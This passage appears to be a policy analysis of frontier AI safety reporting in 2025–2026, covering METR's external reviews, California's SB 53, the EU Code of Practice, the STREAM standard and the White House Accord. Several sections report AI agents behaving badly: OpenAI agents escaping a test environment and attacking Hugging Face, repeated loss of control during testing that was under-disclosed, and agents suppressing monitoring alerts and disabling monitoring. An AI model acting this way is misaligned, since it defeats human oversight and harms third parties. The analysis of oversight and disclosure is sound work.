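Readers learn the most from an evaluator's own report. METR published one on GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June 2026, the day of the model's limited preview, and one on Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September. Publishing at release lets people compare the evaluator's account with the company's while the model is new. METR lists both reports as partnerships with the developer, so their publication does not show that METR could have published whatever it found. Some of METR's earlier agreements required it to submit evaluation reports to companies for approval.

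A summary inside the system card is shorter and easier to misread. METR's summary in the Mythos 5.2 card includes Anthropic's "clear majority" claim about research tasks, which a hurried reader could mistake for METR's own measurement. Google writes the summary itself, so its testers do not choose the wording.

Anthropic's note on the Center for AI Safety in the Fable 5 and Mythos 5 card is one of the shortest accounts of an outside review. It is one line long and omits the group's conclusions.

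### What METR's reviews can attest

Before STREAM came out, METR had tried something like its attestations, in which an outsider vouches for withheld details. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), OpenAI's answers to an assurance checklist on GPT-5 made METR more confident that the measured capabilities were not misleading. In the October review of Anthropic, METR did more than an attestation requires by commenting on whether the redactions were justified and whether they affected its conclusions. Readers can see the questions in that checklist but not Anthropic's answers.

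The reviews give little information about the ChemBio benchmarks that STREAM covers. METR did not review the two sections on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's February risk report, saying it lacks the expertise. METR's work therefore doesn't show whether Anthropic's private biology questions are hard, or how many attempts the model had at each. A biosecurity organisation such as SecureBio would be better suited to attest to those details.

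The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard applies to the outside assessor, while STREAM applies to the company's report. The two could be used together, with an evaluator that follows AEF-1 vouching for details that a company leaves out of its report under STREAM. Neither standard can force a company to share unpublished material, so the company decides who sees it unless a law requires access.

### How independent the reviewers are

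For METR, money is a smaller problem than access to models, which is harder to replace. METR does not accept payment for its assessments and is funded by donations, although companies give it access to models and let it use them for free. METR acknowledged in the Frontier Risk Report that its work depends on strong relationships with companies, and that this affected how it designed the exercise and how hard it resisted redactions.

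Reviewers' publication rights have improved. Anthropic could veto publication of the March and May reviews, but METR could say throughout that a review was under way, so people would probably have noticed if one was never published. Anthropic used its editorial control only to have METR rephrase one minor point in March. METR wanted to limit companies to redactions in future, and when it described the terms in November, it mentioned only a right to redact non-public information.

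The company also chooses the reviewer. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of the company's directors, can request an external review of the risk report. In an August commentary, *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz noted that the trust had not done so and thought it should next time. A reviewer appointed by the trust would have less reason to worry about staying on good terms with management.

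Developers also have very few reviewers to choose from. METR lists 15 model evaluation reports since 2023, but only two are from 2026, despite the dozens of major models released that year. Twelve were partnerships with OpenAI or Anthropic, and the other three covered Chinese models without the developers' involvement. Häggström's *The situation we are in* quotes a statement, apparently from METR staff, describing METR and other independent organisations as "woefully under-resourced" for the scale and pace of AI development.

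Having AI companies' secrets also makes a small organisation a target. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole a key to its account for public models in March and probed its systems in May but failed to reach internal data. It believes they got no sensitive information, but it called both incidents near-misses and spent more on security afterwards. A company that wants to limit outside access can cite such incidents as a reason.

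### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026, Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators, outsiders who work within the company with continuing access. McCandlish wrote that METR's November assessment was separate from that commitment but illustrated why such evaluators are a good idea, since reviewers with more access get a clearer picture.

One argument for embedded evaluators is that they could raise concerns sooner. METR's comments on Anthropic's models of 15 July appeared nearly four months later, on 5 November, and by then Anthropic had trained at least two more models. An embedded evaluator could have raised the question about the early warning threshold while the July models were still Anthropic's best. An embedded evaluator could also consult original records. When METR asked about the survey follow-ups, it received only summaries of the conversations. It could say that it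 had no reason to suspect strong pressure on the employees, but it could not check.

METR has proposed that developers work with it to produce regular public evidence on internal incidents, whether agents could get away with causing serious harm, and how much AI is speeding up research. Regular assessments would make it harder for a company to pick a convenient moment for a review.

An evaluator embedded in a company may still lack the right to publish. Of METR's assessments of Anthropic, the one with the most access was also the most heavily redacted. An evaluator who spends months among a company's staff may also come to share their assumptions, and has more to lose if the company ends the arrangement. An embedded evaluator would need at least the right METR had in November to say when the company had redacted something and whether the redaction mattered to the findings. The public would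 also need to be told if the evaluator left early, a disclosure the companies in METR's spring exercise could have prevented.

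## What drove the changes

Between early 2025 and late 2026, Google and OpenAI began reporting more promptly, Meta's safety reporting became far more detailed, and Anthropic began publishing long risk reports. The possible causes, which overlap in time, are new laws, the companies' own policies, more dangerous models, public criticism, rivals' reports, STREAM, and a run of security incidents. The fact that something happened before a change is weak evidence that it caused the change. The evidence is stronger if the companies that changed and the information they added also match what we would expect from that cause. A developer's own explanation is stronger evidence still, although companies have reasons to prefer flattering explanations.

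### What California requires companies to publish

California's governor signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, on 29 September 2025, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). It took effect in January 2026. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the text, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. The most extensive duties apply to "large frontier developers", whose revenue, including that of affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

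A large developer must publish a transparency report before or at the same time as it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report gives basic facts, such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses, and it must also summarise:

- the company's assessments of catastrophic risk
- the results of those assessments
- how far outside evaluators took part
- the other steps the company took under its safety framework

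A system card that contains this information is enough. The company may redact details to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must then describe and justify the redaction, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

These rules would have settled part of the argument over the late reports of 2025. Under SB 53, a company "deploys" a model when it makes the model available to a third party for use, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate it. If Gemini 2.5 Pro exceeded the computing threshold, Google could not have delayed its report by calling the model experimental. It is harder to tell whether GPT-4.1 would have needed a report. OpenAI could no longer have relied on its own view of which models count as frontier models, but outsiders often don't know how much computing a model used. Each company's own framework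 also sets out how it decides whether a modification is substantial enough to require a new report.

The narrow definition of catastrophic risk covers a single incident in which a model materially contributes to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage. The model must also have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, escaped its developer's or user's control, or committed a cyberattack or certain serious crimes without meaningful human oversight. A test of how much a model helps a human hacker might therefore fall outside the definition, although most companies publish such tests.

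Because the duty is only to publish "summaries", readers may get little detail. A company could arguably satisfy most of it by writing that it tested its model for help with biological weapons, found it below the threshold in its framework, and hired one outside evaluator. But readers would not know which test the company used, how many questions it had, how testers elicited the model's best performance, or how people scored on it. The report would meet almost none of STREAM's 28 criteria.

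SB 53 only encourages companies to follow best practice in these disclosures, so adopting STREAM would remain optional even if the whole industry considered it the best standard.

A large developer sends California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. These summaries are exempt from the state's public records law. A California State Assembly analysis from September 2025 shows that an earlier version of the law would have made such assessments public, but late amendments removed that requirement. The same amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. An earlier Assembly analysis describes annual third-party audits starting in 2030, which are also missing from the final law.

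### What the EU Code sends to regulators

The EU's AI Act applies to any company that offers its models on the EU market. Wan and colleagues explain that a company can show it complies by following the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI or by other means. The Code's safety and security chapter, which the European Commission published in July 2025, requires signatories to send a report on each covered model to the AI Office, the Commission's regulator for these models.

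That report is much closer to the STREAM standard. It includes the relevant test results and describes the tasks, the scoring and the elicitation. However, the company has to publish only a summary, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. The company may remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken its safeguards.

| Information | SB 53: published | EU Code: sent to the AI Office | STREAM: published |
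| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Test results | Summary | All relevant results | Summary figures, uncertainty and number of runs |
| Tasks and grading | No specific duty | Description | Format, size, answer key and graders |
| Elicitation | No specific duty | Description | Methods, with specifics for full credit |
| Human comparison | No specific duty | Where applicable | Scores and details of the participants, or a reason for having none |
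| Examples | No specific duty | At least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation | A sample question and answer |
| What would change the conclusion | General thresholds, in the safety framework | Foreseeable conditions under which the case for release would fail | Results that would have changed it |

A regulator in Brussels may therefore hold many of the details that Reed and colleagues could not find in public reports. Outside researchers still cannot tell whether a company left a detail out of its system card or never recorded it.

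California's SB 53 requires companies to publish something on time, though it can be short. The EU's Code requires detail, most of which stays private. Neither gives outsiders a right to the information they would need to interpret a biology score.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) says that California's SB 53 has already inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Mondaq, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*, 2026), so it can have influenced the reports of 2025 and 2026 only if companies prepared early. Illinois's SB 315 also came after California's law and cannot explain improvements in 2025.

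### Whether the laws changed the reports

If SB 53 led companies to publish reports sooner, launch-day reports should have begun when the law took effect in January 2026, or somewhat earlier at companies that prepared for it. Google and OpenAI were publishing cards for their flagship models on launch day by November and December 2025, after the governor had signed the law but before it took effect. They may have been preparing for the law, but the timing fits equally well with trying to avoid another round of bad press.

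OpenAI also published a system card with the limited preview of GPT-5.6, as would be expected under SB 53, which counts giving a small group of customers access for ordinary use as deployment. It is less clear whether Google published the Gemini 4 Argon card on time. The card was on time only if the first users were mainly evaluating the model, or if nobody outside Google had access until the card came out. Google could also have published the required summaries elsewhere.

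Meta published its safety report on Muse Spark in spring 2026, a few months after SB 53 took effect. The law could explain why Meta published a report, but hardly why it used about 55 pages to describe its tests and elicitation methods when a summary would have been enough.

Meta is also the best test of whether signing the EU Code improved public reports, because it publicly refused to sign in July 2025. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the whole Code, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta's reports improved more clearly than any of theirs, which is the opposite of what one would expect if signing made public reports better.

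This comparison does not isolate the Code's effect. Meta still has to comply with the AI Act, so its staff may have had to collect much of the same information anyway. The Code also deals mainly with reports to regulators, and it could have improved those without affecting public ones. The Chinese developers provide little further evidence. According to Wan and colleagues, no company in the 2025 index based outside Europe and the United States had signed any part of the Code. Most of these companies disclosed little, but they differ from Anthropic and Google in too many other ways to show whether signing made the difference.

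Wan and colleagues conclude that the Code came out too late to affect how much companies disclosed in the 2025 index, but they do see its influence on the content of some disclosures. Rishi Bommasani, who leads the index, helped write the Code and so had some reason to look for its effects. This makes the finding that it did not affect the amount of disclosure slightly more credible.

### Two disputes about compliance

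SB 53 requires a company to follow its own safety framework, and the first public accusation that a company had broken this rule came within weeks of the law taking effect. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model it rated "High" for cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said OpenAI's framework required special safeguards at that level to prevent a model from deceiving its developers or sabotaging safety research. The group could find no sign that OpenAI had put them in place.

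OpenAI denied any breach (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). It said the safeguards were necessary only if a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability in testing. OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify it in the model's system card.

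The Midas Project replied that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led global benchmarks for autonomous work, and that OpenAI should have clarified the rule before the release. Nathan Calvin of Encode, which sponsored SB 53, did not find the wording ambiguous. OpenAI's admission that it has no definitive test of long-range autonomy also weakens its position. It used proxy tests and the judgement of internal experts, which outsiders cannot easily check.

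California's attorney general would not confirm or deny an investigation, and no public finding or penalty seems to have followed. Only the attorney general can sue under SB 53, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which equals 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest company that counts as a large developer.

The dispute suggests that SB 53 could have the side effect of discouraging the kind of advance commitment that STREAM asks for. The state can enforce a commitment much more easily if a company has said exactly which result would trigger a safeguard than if it has only promised to weigh all the evidence. No developer has given this as a reason for vagueness, but the law is more likely to have this effect than to lead developers to adopt precise thresholds.

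The second case is a lawsuit about what OpenAI disclosed. In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. California served OpenAI with a subpoena in September. The state's Department of Justice announced the subpoena in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) and said it was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California laws.

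On 16 November, California sued OpenAI. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI had admitted to investigators that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. If both figures are based on the same definition, OpenAI had disclosed no more than a third of the incidents.

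OpenAI says it has been open since the attack. Its spokesperson told the Associated Press that it had published detailed technical and independent reports and was sharing information with the attorney general (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The attorney general's office says OpenAI has not answered its "detailed questions" (Los Angeles Times, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*). No court has ruled on the allegations.

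The state makes two claims, unfair competition and public nuisance (International Business Times UK, *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*). The first covers any unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practice and carries a penalty of $2,500 per violation for each defendant. The state chose these older, broader laws for its largest case against an AI developer, which suggests that SB 53 is a limited tool for incidents of this kind.

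SB 53 requires companies to report "critical safety incidents" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, but not to the public. Three of the four kinds of incident involve actual harm, such as injury or death. In the fourth, a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour and in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Lawyers could dispute whether the attack on Hugging Face qualifies. Even if it does, the public would learn of it under SB 53 only through an anonymised annual summary, starting in 2027.

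Ziosi and colleagues describe the idea behind SB 53 as "trust but verify", in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and government bodies check it. They accept that California still has to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and make sure it hears about serious incidents. They are close to the subject, since one has moved to the Office of Emergency Services and another to Anthropic. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) is more critical and calls the law a "foundational but limited" regime. So far, at least in public, California has relied on companies' disclosures much more than it has checked them.

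### Safety frameworks and danger thresholds

A company that has promised to act when a model reaches a threshold has to report at each release whether the model has reached it. If frameworks drive reporting, companies with specific thresholds should write more about the risks those thresholds cover, and should write the most when a model is close to a threshold.

The evidence partly supports this. The companies with the most detailed reports have such thresholds, and Meta's long report accompanied a model that, without safeguards, met the company's "high risk" level for chemical and biological weapons. In the GPT-5.3-Codex case, OpenAI linked new text in a system card to the meaning of its framework, just as a model first reached the "High" level for cybersecurity. Developers have explained few other changes so directly.

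But reaching a threshold can also lead a company to write less. Results near the threshold need the most explanation, and a company can skip that explanation if it assumes its model has reached the threshold, as OpenAI now does for biology. This may be why the biology sections in the cards for OpenAI's later models are not especially long. A threshold also gives a company a reason to make an argument, but the argument is not necessarily good, as was the case in OpenAI's o1-preview card in 2024.

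#### Anthropic's policy of February 2026

The clearest link between a safety framework and a new kind of document is at Anthropic. The company completely rewrote its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, on 24 February 2026. It built the new version around risk reports and "Frontier Safety Roadmaps", according to its policy page, *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Anthropic issued the August risk report, which METR later reviewed, under this policy.

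The policy made risk reports regular, but Anthropic had already published a pilot report on sabotage in October 2025 and another on Opus 4.6 two weeks before the change. SB 53 may have contributed, since it had just started to require confidential summaries of the risk from internal use. But it did not require anything as long or as public as Anthropic's reports, so the company's own choice explains more of their content.

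The same revision weakened Anthropic's earlier pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors.

This exchange may make reports more honest, because a company that no longer faces an automatic pause has less to lose from a frank assessment. It may also mean that test results now have fewer consequences, and that a long report only appears to make up for the missing promise. METR's reviews offer some support for the first view, because Anthropic corrected its text and let outsiders publish disagreements. But METR also found that Anthropic had not specified how much misbehaviour would change its mind about sabotage, and a company that keeps its options open has little reason to specify this.

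### Criticism and rankings

If public criticism drove the changes, the criticized companies should have improved soon afterwards in the respects critics complained about. Google fits this pattern well. British lawmakers protested in August 2025 that the Gemini 2.5 Pro report was late, and in November Google published the Gemini 3 Pro card on launch day. Meta fits more loosely. Critics said in April 2025 that the Llama 4 card lacked detail, and Meta's next flagship report was detailed. Neither company has said that it changed because of the criticism.

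The one well-documented effect of rankings is that the companies in the Foundation Model Transparency Index published new information in the reports they filed for it in 2024, though little of that information was about dangerous capabilities. The effect did not last at every company. Among the six companies in all three editions, Meta fell from first in 2023 to last in 2025, and OpenAI fell from second to second-to-last, according to Stanford HAI. AI21 Labs rose from second-to-last to first.

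Public ranking does not seem to have shamed companies into steady improvement. Meta had two years of scores to respond to and still lost marks in 2025, though partly because the questions were stricter. xAI has done badly in every comparison and has improved only somewhat. Criticism probably works better when it concerns something simple and visible, such as a missing document, because a journalist can check in a minute whether a card exists. An expert needs hours to find out whether the card explains its elicitation properly.

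### Imitation and the proposed standards

If companies copied each other, the same features should appear at one company after another, especially among those in regular contact. Same-day cards at Google and OpenAI and separate safety reports at Google and Meta look like imitation, but similar companies facing the same law and critics could have adopted them independently.

Comparing members of the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body, with other companies gives a rough test of its influence. Members were no more transparent overall in the 2025 index. The five that Wan and colleagues list (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) averaged 38.4 marks, and the other eight companies averaged about 42. On the 14 questions about capabilities, risks and mitigations, however, the five members averaged 6 marks, while the four frontier developers outside the Forum (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral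 and xAI) averaged 2.25.

That pattern could have arisen because members shared advice about safety testing and little else, or because the companies that joined already cared about safety testing. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI helped found the Forum, so their interest in safety testing must have begun before they were members.

STREAM's effects should be more specific. They should appear only after August 2025, be larger for chemical and biological benchmarks than for other tests, and include the reporting of items that few people had requested before, such as a sample question or the time that safety staff had to consider the results.

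The STREAM reporting standard has not clearly changed what developers publish. The most visible increase in numerical detail was in cyber tests, which STREAM's first version does not cover. Anthropic appears to have stopped publishing the biology thresholds that would have counted towards meeting the standard. OpenAI now gives human comparisons for some biology tests, but it had already done so for at least one test in its o3 report, before STREAM existed. No developer seems to have named the standard as a reason for a change.

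STREAM may still have had some influence. Company staff may have commented on drafts, and employees who read the checklist could have remembered an item without citing it. Small improvements, such as OpenAI adding the virology test's format to the test's name, could have come about this way. But a careful author would also make that change after noticing that readers were confusing two versions of a test.

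### The incidents of 2026 and the White House Accord

The Hugging Face attack directly affected one kind of reporting. OpenAI's spokesperson described the technical and independent reports, and a framework for identifying when agents act against instructions, as steps taken "since the Hugging Face incident". According to Boone, the company also disclosed in October that agents in internal use had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring.

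These disclosures concern what models did, and they came too late to explain most of the other changes. Google was already publishing on launch day in 2025, and Meta published its Muse Spark report about three months before the attack. Nothing suggests that the incidents led any company to describe its biology benchmarks more fully.

The lawsuit may even discourage disclosure. The attorney general cited OpenAI's disclosure about disabled monitoring, and a later OpenAI research report on the difficulty of supervising capable models, as evidence against the company. Wan and colleagues had suggested that fear of lawsuits discourages companies from publishing risks, and this case could add to that fear. But the state also accuses OpenAI of disclosing too few incidents, so withholding information carries legal risk too.

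The federal government has added little that the public can read. In August 2026 Axios reported that the White House would not publish its framework for voluntary testing of frontier models. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objected that outsiders would not know the criteria, the evaluators or the results (*The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation*, Homeland Security News Wire). He accepted that some details must stay secret to avoid helping attackers, but saw no such reason to hide the definition of a covered model.

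The White House Accord followed on 29 September. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary and unenforceable in court. An external auditor could check a company's claims about its tests, a check that SB 53 does not require, but the reported terms do not require the auditor's findings to be published. It is also too early to look for an effect, because so few reports have been published since.

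### How well the evidence supports each cause

In the table, "documented" means that the developer linked the change to the cause in a statement or filing. "Timing only" means that the timing of the change fits the cause, but the developer has not linked the two in this way.

| Cause | Grade | Deciding evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SB 53 | Timing only | Fits launch-day reports, but the law requires much less detail than Meta published |
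| EU Code | Unsupported for the amount of public detail | Meta refused to sign and improved anyway |
| Companies' own frameworks | Documented at Anthropic | The February 2026 policy provides for risk reports |
| Models reaching thresholds | Documented once, at OpenAI; otherwise timing only | New text in the GPT-5.3-Codex card |
| Criticism and rankings | Documented for the 2024 index; timing only for model reports | Companies' filings for the index |
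| Imitation | Timing only | Similar features at several companies |
| STREAM and other proposed standards | Unsupported | Cyber tests gained more numbers than biology tests |
| Incidents of 2026 | Documented for OpenAI's incident reports; unsupported for biology tests | OpenAI's statement to the Associated Press |
| White House Accord | Unsupported | Too recent, with no reported duty to publish |

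The grades depend partly on how willing companies are to explain why they made changes. A company is much more likely to say that its own policy led to a new report than to admit that it responded to a newspaper's criticism or copied a rival, so the table probably understates the influence of criticism and imitation.

### Each company's own priorities

Stanford HAI's Transparency Index instead attributes disclosure mainly to how far each company chooses to prioritise transparency, and much less to industry-wide incentives. Its evidence is the spread of scores in 2025, when the best companies scored around 75, a middle group around 35, and the lowest around 15. If shared incentives were decisive, companies selling similar products under similar laws should have scored closer together.

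Reporting varies widely even among companies that signed the same Code, which is evidence against attributing the changes to a single law or standard. The interviews on social impacts also support this view, since company staff described some omissions as deliberate.

This argument overlooks that companies may face different incentives. IBM sells mainly to businesses that want documentation, while a company that publishes little about its models may have customers who never ask for it. An apparent difference in priorities could therefore be a difference in markets. Explaining disclosure by priorities is also hard to test, because outsiders usually judge a company's priorities by what it discloses.

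Scores from one year also provide little evidence of why a company changes. If priorities explain Meta's changes, those priorities must have shifted one way between 2024 and 2025 and the other way by spring 2026, and those shifts would also need explaining. The team published its view in December 2025, before SB 53 took effect, when companies had few legal duties to publish safety results. A legal minimum should most affect the companies that care least about publishing these results, so xAI is a better test of the law than Anthropic. xAI published a broader card for Grok 4.20 in April 2026, three months after SB 53 took effect, but it has not said why.
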